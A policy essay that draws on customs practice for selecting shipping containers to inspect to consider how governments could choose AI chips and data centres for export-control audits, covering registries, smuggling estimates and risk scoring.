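# Selecting AI Compute for Audit: What Customs Practice in Choosing Containers Implies

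## Why few containers are opened, and what an audit of AI compute would check

Much of the world's trade travels by sea in containers, and no customs service has the staff to open more than a small fraction of them. Officers therefore collect information about each shipment before it arrives, use it to judge how likely the shipment is to hide something, and examine the ones that worry them. This way of choosing is called targeting.

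Governments that restrict exports of AI chips face the same difficulty as customs services, because chips and the sites that hold them far outnumber the people who could visit them. AI compute means the specialised chips that companies use to train and run AI models, and the servers and data centres that hold those chips. An audit of AI compute is any check that the chips' location, holder and use match what their owner or exporter has declared. Auditors have to choose which chips and sites to check, and customs services have decades of practice at making such choices.

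### From the factory to the port gate

A factory packs and seals a container bound for the United States. At least 24 hours before the container is loaded onto the ship, the carrier must send the cargo manifest to US Customs and Border Protection (CBP), and the importer must file ten more data items, such as the country of origin. A CBP computer system scores the shipment based on these records.

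GAO's *Maritime Cargo Security* (2025), a review by the audit office of the US Congress, describes how CBP checks US-bound containers. CBP stations officers at 61 foreign ports, which accounted for 72 percent of US-bound cargo by volume in 2022. If a shipment looks risky, the officers ask the host country's customs service to scan it, and to open it if the scan is suspicious. If the host declines, CBP can forbid the carrier to load the container, or let it sail and examine it on arrival. During the voyage, officers keep reading the records, which by then include a plan of where each container sits on the ship. At the US port, the container passes a radiation detector. Officers X-ray the containers they have flagged, and if an image shows something odd, they may send the container to an examination station, where staff unpack it.

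"Inspected" could refer to any of four quite different things along this route.

| Level of checking | What happens | Which US-bound containers |
|---|---|---|
| Scored by computer | Software compares the shipment's records with rules about risk | All |
| Scanned for radiation | The container passes through a detector at the port | All, under CBP policy; the law insists on it only at the 22 busiest ports |
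| Imaged by X-ray | Officers study a picture of the contents for anomalies | Mainly those with high scores, plus others that officers pick |
| Opened by hand | Staff take the goods out and examine them | Mostly those that an image or other evidence has left in doubt |

### Where "fewer than 2 percent" comes from

The usual figure for the share of containers that customs services inspect comes from the UN Office on Drugs and Crime (UNODC). In June 2012 its head told a meeting of customs chiefs that more than 500 million containers move around the world each year and that "only 2 percent are inspected" (UNODC 2012). By February 2014 the office had changed the wording to less than two per cent "physically inspected" (UNODC 2014).

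Neither text gives a method or a source. The change of wording matters because a container that is X-rayed and immediately released might count under the first version but not the second. The 500 million must be journeys, since one container makes several trips a year, and 2 percent of them would still be 10 million inspections. A world average also hides the difference between ports with a trained targeting unit and ports without one. UNODC was using the number to argue for its own programme of port control units, which doesn't suggest the number is false but is some reason to want to see how it was calculated.

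The figure is now more than twelve years old, and a better one is hard to find. *Hold up* (Szakonyi, 2026) reported in August that the US government does not disclose how often its agencies hold shipments. CBP targets shipments, and a shipment may fill ten containers or share one with several others, so a percentage of shipments can differ a lot from a percentage of containers. The safe reading is that customs services open at most a few containers in every hundred, and probably fewer.

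Whether a few containers in every hundred is enough remains unsettled. GAO found in its 2025 review that the Department of Homeland Security, CBP's parent, had no measurable goals for judging its approach to securing ships and cargo.

### Why checking everything failed

In 2007 Congress tried to end selection by requiring every US-bound container to pass through both radiation detectors and imaging equipment at a foreign port before loading, by July 2012. In May 2012 the Secretary of Homeland Security extended the deadline to July 2014. GAO's *Supply Chain Security* (2012) reported that CBP had faced numerous challenges at its pilot ports, had not achieved full scanning, and had not yet acted on a 2009 recommendation to study whether full scanning was feasible and what cheaper alternatives there might be. Later secretaries granted further extensions. The requirement remains in the statute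 but has not taken effect, and in January 2025 GAO still described CBP as asking host governments to scan only high-risk containers.

Few containers are opened partly because so many arrive. US seaports received about 13.4 million in fiscal year 2011, or some 37,000 a day. If one crew could unpack and repack four containers a day, opening them all would take more than 9,000 crews working every day of the year. Delays also cost money. Szakonyi describes a glass importer that had one container inspected. The process took 17 days and held up nine other containers on the same bill of lading. Getting all ten out of the terminal cost nearly $45,000.

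But CBP does scan everything for radiation, despite the volume. The scan is quick and takes place on American soil, at a gate every container must pass to leave the port. The 2007 law required a slower check in foreign ports, where CBP can only make requests. A designer of AI compute audits should distinguish between these cases, because some checks on chips are quick, like a radiation scan, while others are slow, like unpacking a container.

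### AI chips and the rules an audit would test

An AI chip is a processor built to do the arithmetic of neural networks very fast. Nvidia's H100, released in 2022, is the usual unit of comparison. Manufacturers commonly mount eight of them in a server, and a large data centre holds tens of thousands. US companies design most of the AI chips sold abroad, but factories elsewhere make them, and a chip may pass through a server manufacturer, a distributor and a reseller before it reaches its user. Jacob Feldgoise of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, points out in an interview in *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) that each of these sales is an opportunity for smuggling. Because the chips are made outside the US, many never pass through a US port, so the export control agency has no checkpoint of its own where it could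 stop them.

That agency, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) in the US Commerce Department, has restricted exports of the most advanced chips to China since October 2022. Its rules sort chips by total processing performance (TPP), which is roughly how many trillion operations a chip can do per second, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on.

The export controls allow some sales under licence, which makes an auditor's work harder. Under BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), in force since January, the bureau decides case by case whether to license sales to China and Macau of chips below 21,000 TPP, such as Nvidia's H200. An H200 in Shanghai may therefore be legal, and an auditor needs the licence record to know. The trade law firm ST&R explains, in *BIS Clarifies Export Licensing Requirement for Advanced Computing Items*,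 that exporters also need a licence to supply a company in another country if its headquarters or ultimate parent is in China, so the auditor has to establish who owns the firm that has the chips.

### The rule of November 2026

Until late 2026, export controls had a large gap, because a Chinese company that could not buy the chips could rent time on them in a neighbouring country. BIS had taken the view since 2009 that renting out computing power over a network was not an export, as the law firm Wiley recounts in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). In mid-November, BIS (2026) announced a rule, written by the Treasury and the National Security Council, that is meant to close this gap. It took effect on 19 November.

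One half of the rule concerns shipments. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, which the rule describes as having "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion". Diversion means moving controlled goods to a place, user or use that the rules forbid. Companies with US headquarters are exempt if they file monthly reports, according to *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026).

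The other half concerns data centres anywhere in the world. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) sets out the terms. A supplier needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go into a data centre that provides more than 12,000,000 TPP of computing power to companies with a headquarters or ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. Data centres that already had such customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. The rule exempts commercial recommendation systems, the software that picks what an online shop or social network shows its users. Johnson's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026) reports that the rule also requires data centres and chip exporters to investigate who owns or controls their customers. These checks should leave records that an auditor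 can request.

The threshold of 12,000,000 TPP is equivalent to about 760 H100s, or 95 servers of eight chips each, which is a small installation by industry standards. An H100 performs about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so its TPP is 1,979 × 8, or about 15,832, and dividing 12,000,000 by 15,832 gives 758. Nvidia's newer B200 is more than twice as fast, so a little over 300 of them are enough to reach the threshold.

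Two details of the rule will make auditing difficult. The threshold counts only the computing power that goes to the customers in question, so a hall with 10,000 H100s stays under the limit if only 700 of them serve Chinese companies. Morrison Foerster advises operators to consider keeping that capacity separate. The rule also adds together "linked data centres", meaning sites that share work over a network as one system. If three linked sites each devote 300 H100s to Chinese customers, they provide about 14.2 million TPP together, which is over the limit, but an auditor who visited only one would find about 4.7 million and see nothing wrong.

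### Shipment, possession and use

Audits under these rules can examine a shipment in transit, the possession of chips at a site, or the use of those chips, and the methods for each have little in common.

Checking a shipment of AI hardware is the closest equivalent to inspecting a container. An officer compares the goods with the papers, checking the model, quantity, serial numbers and buyer's name. The time available for inspection is short, and the quantities are awkwardly small, since the 95 servers that reach the November threshold would fit into a handful of containers.

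Auditors can check possession at any time after delivery, and more than once. The simplest method is to compare what a company bought with what it can show. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) cites press reports that Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, while Nvidia's own inventory of Megaspeed's sites found about 86,000. The gap of about 50,000 is a reason to investigate but does not prove smuggling. An export control agency's standard tool is the end-use check, a visit by officials to confirm who holds an exported item and what it is used for.

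Chips can also be checked remotely. CSET's researchers compared several methods and found that only two met all their criteria: physical inspection, and a technique that estimates a chip's location from the time a signal takes to travel between it and trusted servers. In their simulations, physical inspection never found more diverted chips per dollar than the signal method. The signal method is the closest equivalent in AI compute to the radiation detector, a cheap check that could cover every chip. The researchers still want physical inspections as a supplement, especially to follow up on what the signal method finds.

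Use is the hardest of the three to check. The chips may be in the declared building, held by the declared owner, and still be working for a forbidden customer far away. An auditor can't see this by walking through the hall, and has to look for evidence in contracts, customer accounts, ownership records and the logs of which chips ran whose work. That evidence can go out of date overnight, and the November rule covers a data centre that starts serving forbidden customers long after the chips arrived. Inspecting containers does very little to prepare an auditor for this. Customs services' checks of an importer's books after the goods have cleared are a closer parallel.

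### How many chips, and how many inspectors

Estimates of chip smuggling have wide margins of error. Grunewald and Fist of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) made the first serious one. They multiplied the number of sellers in China's grey market by the volume each was likely to handle, and arrived at about 140,000 chips for 2024. An analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk extended that work into 2025. In April 2026, the research group Epoch AI published its own estimate, which combined the seller method with a second one. The second method scales up known cases of diversion, drawn from indictments and investigative journalism, to account for undiscovered cases. The later studies convert chip counts into H100-equivalents to compare old and new chips.

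| Estimate | Period | Chips (90% range) | H100-equivalents (90% range) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 140,000 (20,000 to 800,000) | 103,000 (13,000 to 599,000) |
| ChinaTalk | to the end of 2025 | 378,000 (191,000 to 1,012,000) | 452,000 (194,000 to 1.3 million) |
| Epoch AI | to the end of 2025 | 466,000 (211,000 to 1,086,000) | 660,000 (290,000 to 1.6 million) |

Tavenner cites "over 450,000" chips for 2024 and 2025 without naming the source. The figure is close to Epoch AI's count of chips, but it would also fit ChinaTalk's total, which is in H100-equivalents and easy to confuse with a count of chips.

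Each later study borrows from CNAS, so the agreement among these three is weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent. The firmest evidence is the list of public allegations, which adds up to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents. Two cases, Megaspeed and the prosecution of employees of the server maker Super Micro, account for almost nine tenths of that total, and many of the allegations have yet to be tested in court. Any higher estimate depends on how much smuggling stays hidden. Epoch AI assumes that between 10 and 80 percent comes to light, with 25 percent as the middle value, a guess based partly on research into tax evasion and corporate fraud. Taken at face value, 300,000 known chips would mean 375,000 in all if 80 percent comes to light, and 3 million if 10 percent does. Epoch AI narrows this range by discounting doubtful allegations and drawing on the grey-market evidence.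 Its totals exclude chips that Chinese companies used remotely, which is the practice the November rule addresses.

BIS makes about 1,500 end-use checks a year, covering every kind of controlled good. If a tenth of them went to AI chips, that would be 150 visits. The bureau has only hundreds of staff, many of whom process licences. It also draws on trade and licensing data, intelligence, tips from industry and confessions by companies that have broken the rules. Feldgoise says the aim is to find and break up the large smuggling rings, since preventing all smuggling would be impossible.

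### Base rate, hit rate and detection probability

People who argue about inspections often confuse three quantities. The base rate is the share of all shipments or sites that are in violation. The hit rate is the share of inspections that find a violation. The detection probability is the chance that an inspection finds a violation when there is one.

Suppose 20 of a country's 1,000 data centres break the rules, a base rate of 2 percent. Auditors can visit 50 sites, and a visit to a violator has an 80 percent chance of uncovering the violation. If they choose sites at random, they can expect to visit one violator and find 0.8 violations, a hit rate of 1.6 percent. If they have information good enough that one in five of the sites they choose is a violator, they can expect to visit 10 violators and catch 8, a hit rate of 16 percent. They would then catch 40 percent of all violators, compared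 with 4 percent under random selection.

That 40 percent is the kind of figure Epoch AI is guessing at when it estimates how much smuggling is discovered. It depends on how many sites the auditors visit, how well they choose them, and what they notice inside, so it can be low even where the detection probability is high.

The hit rate is the only one of the three that an agency can calculate directly from its own records, but a low hit rate can mean either few violations or poor inspections. If the auditors in the example grew careless and missed six violations in ten, their hit rate would fall from 16 to 8 percent. It would also fall to 8 percent if half the violators on their list began to comply. GAO reported that, as of 2012, CBP's search for terrorist weapons had never found a true threat in a cargo container. The hit rate would be zero whether there were no such weapons to find or inspections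 had missed them.

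## Building the list from which audits are drawn

Customs officers can choose only from shipments they know about. CBP gets its list of them from advance filings. Auditors of AI compute have only fragments of such a list, so anyone designing an audit programme must first ask where the rest will come from.

### Filings that arrive before the goods

Carriers used to present the cargo declaration, part of a ship's manifest, on paper. The Trade Act of 2002 required them to send it electronically and before loading. According to GAO, the information typically comes from the bill of lading, the carrier's record of what it has agreed to carry and for whom. The carrier has rarely looked inside the sealed container, so at this stage customs officers know little beyond what the shipper claims is in it.

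The importer's filing, which CBP introduced in January 2009, adds the people and places behind the shipment. Its ten items are the seller, the buyer, the manufacturer, identification numbers for the importer and the consignee, the delivery address, the country of origin, the tariff code, the place where the container was packed and the firm that packed it. Officers can look up each firm's past violations, compare the tariff code with the description on the manifest, and check whether the manufacturer makes such goods. The delivery address shows where the goods are going when the manifest names only a freight forwarder. The packing details show who had a chance to add something to the container.

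Carriers send two more kinds of record. Container status messages report events such as loading and unloading, and whether a container is full or empty. Each message is due within 24 hours of the carrier entering the event in its tracking system, and carriers that don't record these events send no messages. The stow plan, generally due within 48 hours of the ship leaving its last foreign port, lists each container on board with its position, operator and port of unloading.

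The stow plan lets officers find a container that no manifest lists. Suppose a plan shows 8,000 containers and the manifests account for 7,997. CBP's system can display the other three, along with where each one sits on the ship and where it will be unloaded. The plan arrives too late to keep those containers off the ship, but early enough for officers to meet them at the dock. It is also hard to falsify without causing trouble on board, because the carrier needs it to load and unload the ship.

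The gap between Megaspeed's imports and Nvidia's inventory of Megaspeed's sites is the same kind of clue, a disagreement between two records made for different purposes.

### What counts as one item on the list

CBP targets shipments rather than containers because its software combines the filings into one record per shipment, GAO explained in 2012. Officers may examine some or all of the containers in a suspect shipment, or all of a container that the shipment shares with other goods. The unit of selection therefore affects what a check can find. If a smuggler has used one container in a shipment of ten and officers open two at random, they have a 20 percent chance of opening the right one, even when they have chosen the right shipment.

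A list of AI compute could have any of five units.

| Unit | Records to build it from | What one check can settle | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip | Manufacturer's serial numbers | Whether this chip is where its owner declared | Who is using it |
| Server | Server maker's serial numbers and parts lists | Whether a set of chips is complete | Chips removed after the visit |
| Order | Invoices, licences, shipping papers | Whether the buyer received what the seller declared | Later resale |
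| Site | Declared addresses and capacity | How many chips are present, and whose work they do | Other sites that share the work |
| Owner | Company registers, purchase records | Whether purchases match holdings | Shell companies |

Whether the list is made up of chips or sites changes who gets audited. Suppose a supplier has sold 100,000 chips, of which 80,000 are in one large data centre and the rest are split evenly among 200 small customers with one site each. If auditors draw 50 chips by lot, about 40 will be in the large data centre. If they draw 50 sites by lot, at least 49 will belong to small customers, and the chance of drawing the large data centre is about one in four.

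Whether it is better to draw sites or chips depends on the kind of smuggling. Grunewald and Fist (2025), in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, think most smuggling happens after distributors have sold the chips, often through shell companies that buy modest quantities. Drawing sites would reach more of those companies. But Grunewald and Fist also consider cloud companies that buy 10,000 to 100,000 chips a year and divert at least 40 percent of them, and drawing chips would reach these larger buyers more often.

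It makes sense to record individual chips and decide later whether to audit by order, site or owner. Auditors can add up chip records to get any of these totals, but they cannot work back from a site's total to the individual chips. A site's count would still be 5,000 if the operator had sold 500 chips and borrowed 500 others for the day of the visit.

The list also needs a minimum cluster size. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a treaty under which the US and China would lead a coalition to halt the development of AI far more capable than humans. Its register would cover any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. This minimum is roughly a forty-seventh of the threshold in the US rule of November 2026. Lowering the minimum leaves smugglers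 less room, but it brings in many small owners who are much harder to find.

### What the list would have to record

An audit list needs serial numbers so that an inspector can tell apart chips of the same model. It needs a record of every sale, including resales. It also needs the address of the site and the name of the site's operator, who may not own the chips, since many companies keep their servers in someone else's building.

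Reports of loss and destruction are easy to overlook. CNAS's *Preventing AI Chip Smuggling to China* (2023) estimates that about 5 percent of Nvidia's A100 chips fail each year under heavy use. In a stock of 1 million chips, that would be 50,000 failures a year, more than a third of the 140,000 chips that CNAS researchers later estimated were smuggled in 2024. If owners could remove chips from the list just by reporting that they had failed, they could hide many diverted chips among the failures. Under the treaty drafted by Scher and colleagues, a broken chip counts as working until officials have overseen its destruction and recorded it in a certificate.

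### Two proposals and the law as it stands

The 2023 CNAS paper proposed a central registry of exported AI chips. BIS would require exporters to get a licence, which it would normally grant on condition that they reported the data for the registry. Owners would then report any chip they resold, destroyed or lost. Every two weeks BIS would pick serial numbers at random and call in those chips for inspection.

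In 2025, Grunewald and Fist proposed a leaner version, a notification requirement that they believe BIS could introduce without new powers or money. It would apply when more than 100 controlled items changed owner or location within three months and a foreign party or place was involved. The previous owner would send BIS a spreadsheet listing each item's serial number, product name, new owner, new location and transfer dates, and whether the item had been declared lost. Grunewald and Fist modelled the text on an existing reporting rule for thermal imaging cameras.

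The draft has some gaps that smugglers could use:

- The limit of 100 is high for this trade. By the authors' own reading of press reports, the average grey-market seller handles about 200 chips a year, or 50 a quarter.
- It counts "items" without specifying whether a server with eight chips is one item or eight. If it is one, 100 servers could move unreported, and their 800 H100s would exceed the November threshold.
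- Leases do not count as a change of ownership. A company could rent out a whole data centre without reporting anything, as long as the chips stayed where they were.
- Reports are due by the end of the month after the transfer. BIS might not hear of a sale on 1 March until 30 April, whereas CBP hears of a container the day before loading.

The US had adopted neither proposal by early December 2026, but it does have parts of a list. BIS holds licence applications, and exporters must report to it after shipping certain high-performance computers. The November rule adds monthly reports from exempt companies and records of ownership checks. These records cover transactions and customers, and none gives the present location of every chip.

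Other governments also hold some of the information needed. Malaysia's trade ministry announced in July 2025 that companies would need a permit to export or transship high-performance US AI chips. This creates a record of chips that leave the country, but not of those that stay. Singapore charged three people with fraud in 2025 in a $390 million case over servers. Such a prosecution can reveal a great deal about one chain of sales, but only about that chain and only after the sales have taken place.

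### Why a bigger sample cannot mend an incomplete list

An auditor cannot draw a chip that is not on the list. Suppose exporters have sold 1 million controlled chips, a registry lists 900,000 of them, and smugglers have moved 10,000 chips to China.

If the smugglers took registered and unregistered chips at the same rate, 9,000 of the 10,000 smuggled chips are on the registry and make up 1 percent of its entries. Auditors who draw 229 entries at random then have a 90 percent chance of picking at least one missing chip.

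But a smuggler has good reason to use chips that nobody registered. If all 10,000 diverted chips came from the unregistered tenth, the registry would contain none of them. The auditors would then find nothing wrong, whether they checked 229 registered chips or all 900,000. That result would show only that the registered chips were in order, and as many as 100,000 others could still be in China.

A second record would help. If the manufacturers' sales files contain all 1 million serial numbers, auditors can remove the serial numbers in the registry to get a list of the 100,000 missing chips and the first buyer of each. They can then question those buyers. This is the same method as the stow plan's, and it works best at the factory, where few companies are involved. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) gives the narrow supply chain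 as one reason to track chips from manufacture instead of hoping to detect secret data centres.

Chips already sold are harder to list. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the research organisation RAND, propose checking random samples of chips from manufacture to destruction. They concede that existing chips would be a challenge, though auditors might be able to trace many of them retroactively. The paper cites an estimate that Nvidia would ship 1.5 to 2 million H100s in 2024 alone. A registry that started in 2027 and left out chips already sold would omit far more than a tenth of all chips.

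### Finding data centres that nobody declared

If the records leave chips unaccounted for, auditors can look for the buildings that hold them. Scher and colleagues rated several methods of doing this for clusters of different sizes. The table shows their ratings for countries checking on one another, and the power the chips alone would draw at 700 watts per H100.

| Cluster, in H100-equivalents | Chip power | Satellite images | Power monitoring | Supply records | Inspections |
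|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 70 MW | Very useful | Very useful | Very useful | Very useful |
| 10,000 | 7 MW | Very useful | Very useful | Very useful | Very useful |
| 1,000 | 0.7 MW | Somewhat useful | No rating | Very useful | Very useful |
| 100 | 0.07 MW | No rating | No rating | Very useful | Very useful |
| 16 | 0.01 MW | No rating | No rating | Very useful | Somewhat useful |

A large data centre can be detected by its size, electrical substations and waste heat. The biggest also need transmission lines, which are visible even in public satellite images. Aluminium smelters and desalination plants have similar lines, so inspectors might have to visit smelters to check that they don't house servers. Burying the cables would take a long time, and satellite images would show the digging.

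These methods become less effective at the size that matters for US export controls. The 758 H100s that reach the November threshold draw about half a megawatt, which is ordinary for an industrial building. At such a site, auditors would depend on sales records and on visits to addresses that look suspicious in those records. Suppliers of cooling and electrical equipment may also know of buildings that chip sellers do not.

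The ratings reflect the authors' judgement rather than tests, and the one for supply records looks generous. The same authors rate those records only somewhat useful at 100 chips and below for a government searching its own territory, even though that government would have the complete files and foreign inspectors might see only samples.

Baker and colleagues are more sceptical. They class satellite images, supplier information and inspections of suspect sites as supplements that a determined state could evade, for instance by putting a data centre underground or underwater, or by spreading one training run over many small sites. They add that hiding is difficult and risky, because few firms have built an underwater data centre and each outside contractor might reveal the site.

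This disagreement is partly about who is hiding the compute. Baker and colleagues consider a government that wants to deceive other governments. A reseller in Malaysia cannot hide a data centre as easily, and the local authorities may be willing to help find it. Chips that have already reached China are closer to the RAND case, because BIS reportedly cannot investigate freely there.

### Cost, trade secrets and sovereignty

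Exporters can object that this reporting is expensive. Grunewald and Fist don't measure the cost, but they expect it to be minor because large sellers probably track the information already and small ones could fill in the forms by hand.

CNAS estimated that a full registry and inspection programme would cost the government about $10.9 million a year for 500 inspections and $11.8 million for 5,000. Nearly all of that is fixed, mostly the salaries of 33 staff, so the cost per inspection falls from about $22,000 to $2,400. CNAS compares the total with BIS's whole budget, where it would be about 5 percent, but it would be a fifth of the roughly $55 million that BIS had for enforcement in 2025. CNAS suggests starting with a pilot for less than $1 million, using end-use checks that BIS already carries out.

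Owners would also have to give up chips for inspection. CNAS replies that its scheme would call in one chip in 2,000 each year, far fewer than data centres already replace because of ordinary failures.

Trade secrets are a more serious concern. A complete registry would show who had bought how much computing power and where they kept it. Baker and colleagues answer that these facts are less sensitive than the models and algorithms running on the chips, and that the technology they propose for protecting those could protect ownership records too. They respond to the worry that an enemy could use the list to choose targets by citing the US and the Soviet Union, which told each other where their nuclear bases were. That is a good precedent for governments, but it will not reassure a cloud company that fears its competitors. Collecting less data would probably protect companies best. Scher and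 colleagues suggest that foreign inspectors could check samples of sales data and leave the full files with the national authorities.

Those national authorities are also the main answer to concerns about sovereignty. Under the draft treaty, each country would search its own territory and declare what it found, and inspectors from the coalition would verify the result. Large data centres could stay where they are and remain privately owned. All this assumes that the US and China agree, and the paper acknowledges that the political will does not yet exist.

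Even without a treaty, the US can make reporting a condition of buying its chips. Grunewald and Fist point out that a foreign distributor that failed to report would violate US export rules, and that BIS could blacklist it and advise Nvidia to stop supplying it. That threat works on companies that want to buy more chips, but it does little to deter a shell company set up for a single order.

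## Scoring shipments and sites by risk

Once officers have a list, they need to rank its entries. CBP's Automated Targeting System (ATS), in use since 1999, gives each US-bound shipment a risk score, which ranks it by how likely it is to hide a violation.

### From a shipment's records to its score

According to GAO's 2012 description, the system scores each shipment by comparing its combined record with a set of rules. Strategic rules detect general patterns, such as a suspicious relationship between two entries. Tactical rules detect a particular entry identified through intelligence, such as the name of one exporter. An insider's tip-off could be added as a tactical rule. CBP can add tactical rules quickly, but it puts strategic rules through rounds of testing.

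Each rule has a weight, which the software adds to the shipment's score if the record meets the rule's condition. Some rules compare the firms in the record with lists of known terrorists and past offenders. Others check for gaps, such as a missing address. CBP's analysts also rank countries by risk, and since 2008 the system has converted those rankings into points. The total puts the shipment in a low, medium or high risk band.

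CBP keeps its weights secret, so the weights in this example are invented. Suppose a missing address adds 30 points, a supplier with a past violation adds 40, and a high-risk country of origin adds 25, and the high band starts at 90. A shipment with all three scores 95, which puts it in the high band. If the importer then supplies the address, the score drops to 65.

Scores change throughout a journey as firms add or correct data. Importers may file the entry documents, which CBP uses to calculate duties, several days after a shipment arrives. These documents can push the score over the threshold after the goods have left the port. They can also lower it, for instance by confirming that the importer belongs to CBP's trusted-trader programme.

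### What officers do with the score

The band determines the least that officers must do.

| Band | What CBP policy requires | What officers can decide |
|---|---|---|
| High | The system holds the shipment; officers review the record and examine the goods with at least a radiation detector and an imaging machine | To waive the examination for an accepted reason |
| Medium | Officers review the record | To hold the shipment or let it go |
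| Low | No review | To look at the record anyway and hold the shipment |

GAO visited six of the units that review shipments, and officers at all of them treated the score as a starting point. They searched the web, looked up companies in a commercial database and checked visa records. Sometimes they found that a clerical error had raised the score. At five units, officers ran searches to make sure someone looked at every shipment, whatever its band. Officers at one unit worried that further automation would make less use of what they knew about their port's trade.

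High risk scores account for only a small share of X-ray scans. GAO found in 2015 that about 11.6 million shipments had arrived by sea each year from 2009 to 2013, and that the system had rated less than 1 percent of them high risk. Yet CBP X-rayed 4.13 percent of containers in fiscal year 2011. Unless high-risk shipments contained unusually many containers, most of the scans must have come from medium-risk shipments, officers' own picks and routine checks, such as scanning every seventh container off a ship.

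The threshold also affects how much gets checked. In fiscal year 2008, new rules put fewer shipments in the high band, officers did not pick enough others to make up the difference, and CBP missed its scanning target. An agency that audits AI compute could avoid this by deciding the number of visits first and then setting the threshold to match.

### How accurate the score was

CBP judges its score by two rates. The true positive rate is the share rated high risk among examined shipments in which officers found a threat. The false positive rate is the share rated high risk among examined shipments in which they found none. A perfect score would have a true positive rate of 100 percent and a false positive rate of zero. If the system assigned ratings at random, the two rates would be equal.

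In the year from summer 2011, the system gave a high rating to 6.3 percent of shipments with a threat (the true positive rate) and 3.6 percent of shipments without one (the false positive rate). A shipment with a threat was only 1.75 times as likely to have a high rating as one without. Nearly 94 percent of the threats that officers found were in shipments the system had rated medium or low.

These "threats" were stand-ins for real cases, which CBP lacked because its search for terrorist weapons had never found one. A consulting firm had defined them in 2006 as shipments whose contents or handling resembled what the firm would expect of a terrorist shipment. Nobody could check whether that expectation was right. The previous set of rules had a true positive rate of about 20 percent, but CBP had since changed how it calculated the rate, so the lower rate under the new rules does not prove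 that they were worse.

Both rates also leave out shipments that nobody examined. CBP examines nearly all high-risk shipments and few of the others, so almost any undiscovered threat had a medium or low score. The true positive rate across all shipments was therefore probably below 6.3 percent.

For its early 2011 update of the risk score, CBP designed five versions of the rules, narrowed them to two and picked one. It had estimated how many examinations the new rules would cause, but not how many threats they would find, and it could not show GAO that the new version was better than the old. It did not measure the results until 18 months later. It had also set no targets, so it had no standard for judging whether 6.3 percent was good enough.

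### Waivers and unreliable records

Officers can waive the examination of a high-risk shipment if it falls under a standard exception, which is a category that CBP policy lists in advance, or if they have an articulable reason particular to that shipment. For example, an officer may establish that the shipper only shares a name with someone on a terrorist watch list. The port director or a deputy has to approve such a waiver.

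In 2015 GAO found that CBP's policy listed the standard exceptions without defining them. Each of the four units GAO visited had worked out its own definitions, so one port might examine a shipment that another would release. Some officers also did not know how to record an articulable reason for a waiver, so CBP could not count these waivers, although it had told officers in its policy to use them "judiciously".

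GAO then checked what had happened to 40 shipments that CBP had recorded as waived. Officers had waived only 28 of them. They had examined 3 without recording it and had neither examined nor waived 2, and the other 7 should not have counted as high risk. GAO also checked 40 shipments that, according to the records, officers had neither examined nor waived, and the records were right about only 2. GAO did not choose these shipments at random, so the error rates may not hold nationally.

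CBP's own checks had missed most of this. Port directors reviewed no more than 20 shipments for each question on a worksheet, however large the port. Headquarters then counted faulty worksheets instead of faulty shipments, so a worksheet with one error counted the same as a worksheet with twenty. The resulting compliance rate was above 93 percent, so CBP began checking every other year instead of every year.

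The inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS OIG, 2015) found that officers at the port of Houston generally followed the targeting policy but documented waivers and exceptions poorly. In a separate audit of rail cargo from Mexico and Canada, the inspector general found that officers did not always apply the mandatory targeting criteria or use the required radiation detectors (DHS OIG, 2015).

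Errors of this kind also damage the score, because an agency has to test a rule by comparing its predictions with what inspectors found, and a shipment wrongly recorded as waived drops out of that comparison. An auditor of data centres would need a written definition of every ground on which officials can cancel a visit, and a record for each flagged site of whether someone visited, what they found and who approved any waiver.

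CBP has fixed at least some of the problems with waivers. GAO had reported by 2016 that the agency had issued a new policy with criteria for waiving examinations and developed a new process for recording waivers. DHS also accepted GAO's 2012 recommendations on the score itself. It promised that CBP would compare new rules with old ones before adopting them, and would review the score every quarter once CBP had a better way to measure it.

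Outsiders can't easily tell whether the score has become more accurate. In *Smarter Borders, Safer Nation*, Sabatino (2026), a senior CBP official, told Congress in January that the agency still uses ATS to identify high-risk shipments. She reported that large scanners checked more than 17 million sea containers, rail cars and vehicles in fiscal year 2025 and led to the seizure of 110,000 pounds of drugs. She gave no hit rate for the score, and the totals mix targeted scans with routine ones.

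### Scores learned from past inspections

Experts choose the rules and weights in a system like ATS. Software could instead learn them from the results of past inspections. Customs researchers have tried this mainly to detect undervaluation, where an importer declares too low a value to pay less duty.

The best-known model is *DATE* (Kim, Tsai and colleagues, 2020), which researchers built with the World Customs Organization. They used 1.9 million import records from Nigeria. Nigeria inspected nearly all imports, so the data included the outcome for almost every shipment. The model first builds 100 decision trees, which sort shipments by a chain of yes-or-no questions, such as whether the goods weigh more than 100 kilograms. A neural network then learns which answers matter most for a given importer and product. It predicts the probability that each shipment is fraudulent and the extra duty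 that an inspection would bring in.

Kim and colleagues trained the model on data up to 2016 and tested it on 2017, when 2.24 percent of shipments were fraudulent. The table shows the results each method would have achieved if officers had inspected only the 1 percent of shipments it ranked highest.

| Method | Hit rate | Share of all fraud found |
|---|---|---|
| Highest declared value | 2.8% | 1.2% |
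| Unusual shipments, without learning from fraud cases | 5.6% | 2.5% |
| Importers with the worst records | 11.4% | 5.1% |
| XGBoost, a standard decision-tree method | 90.0% | 40.2% |
| DATE | 92.7% | 41.3% |

Most of the improvement over simple methods came simply from learning from past cases. DATE's more elaborate design added less than three points to the hit rate, but it raised the share of recoverable duty from 25 to 45 percent. Kim and colleagues did not test DATE against a full set of expert rules like CBP's, so its advantage over such a system is unknown.

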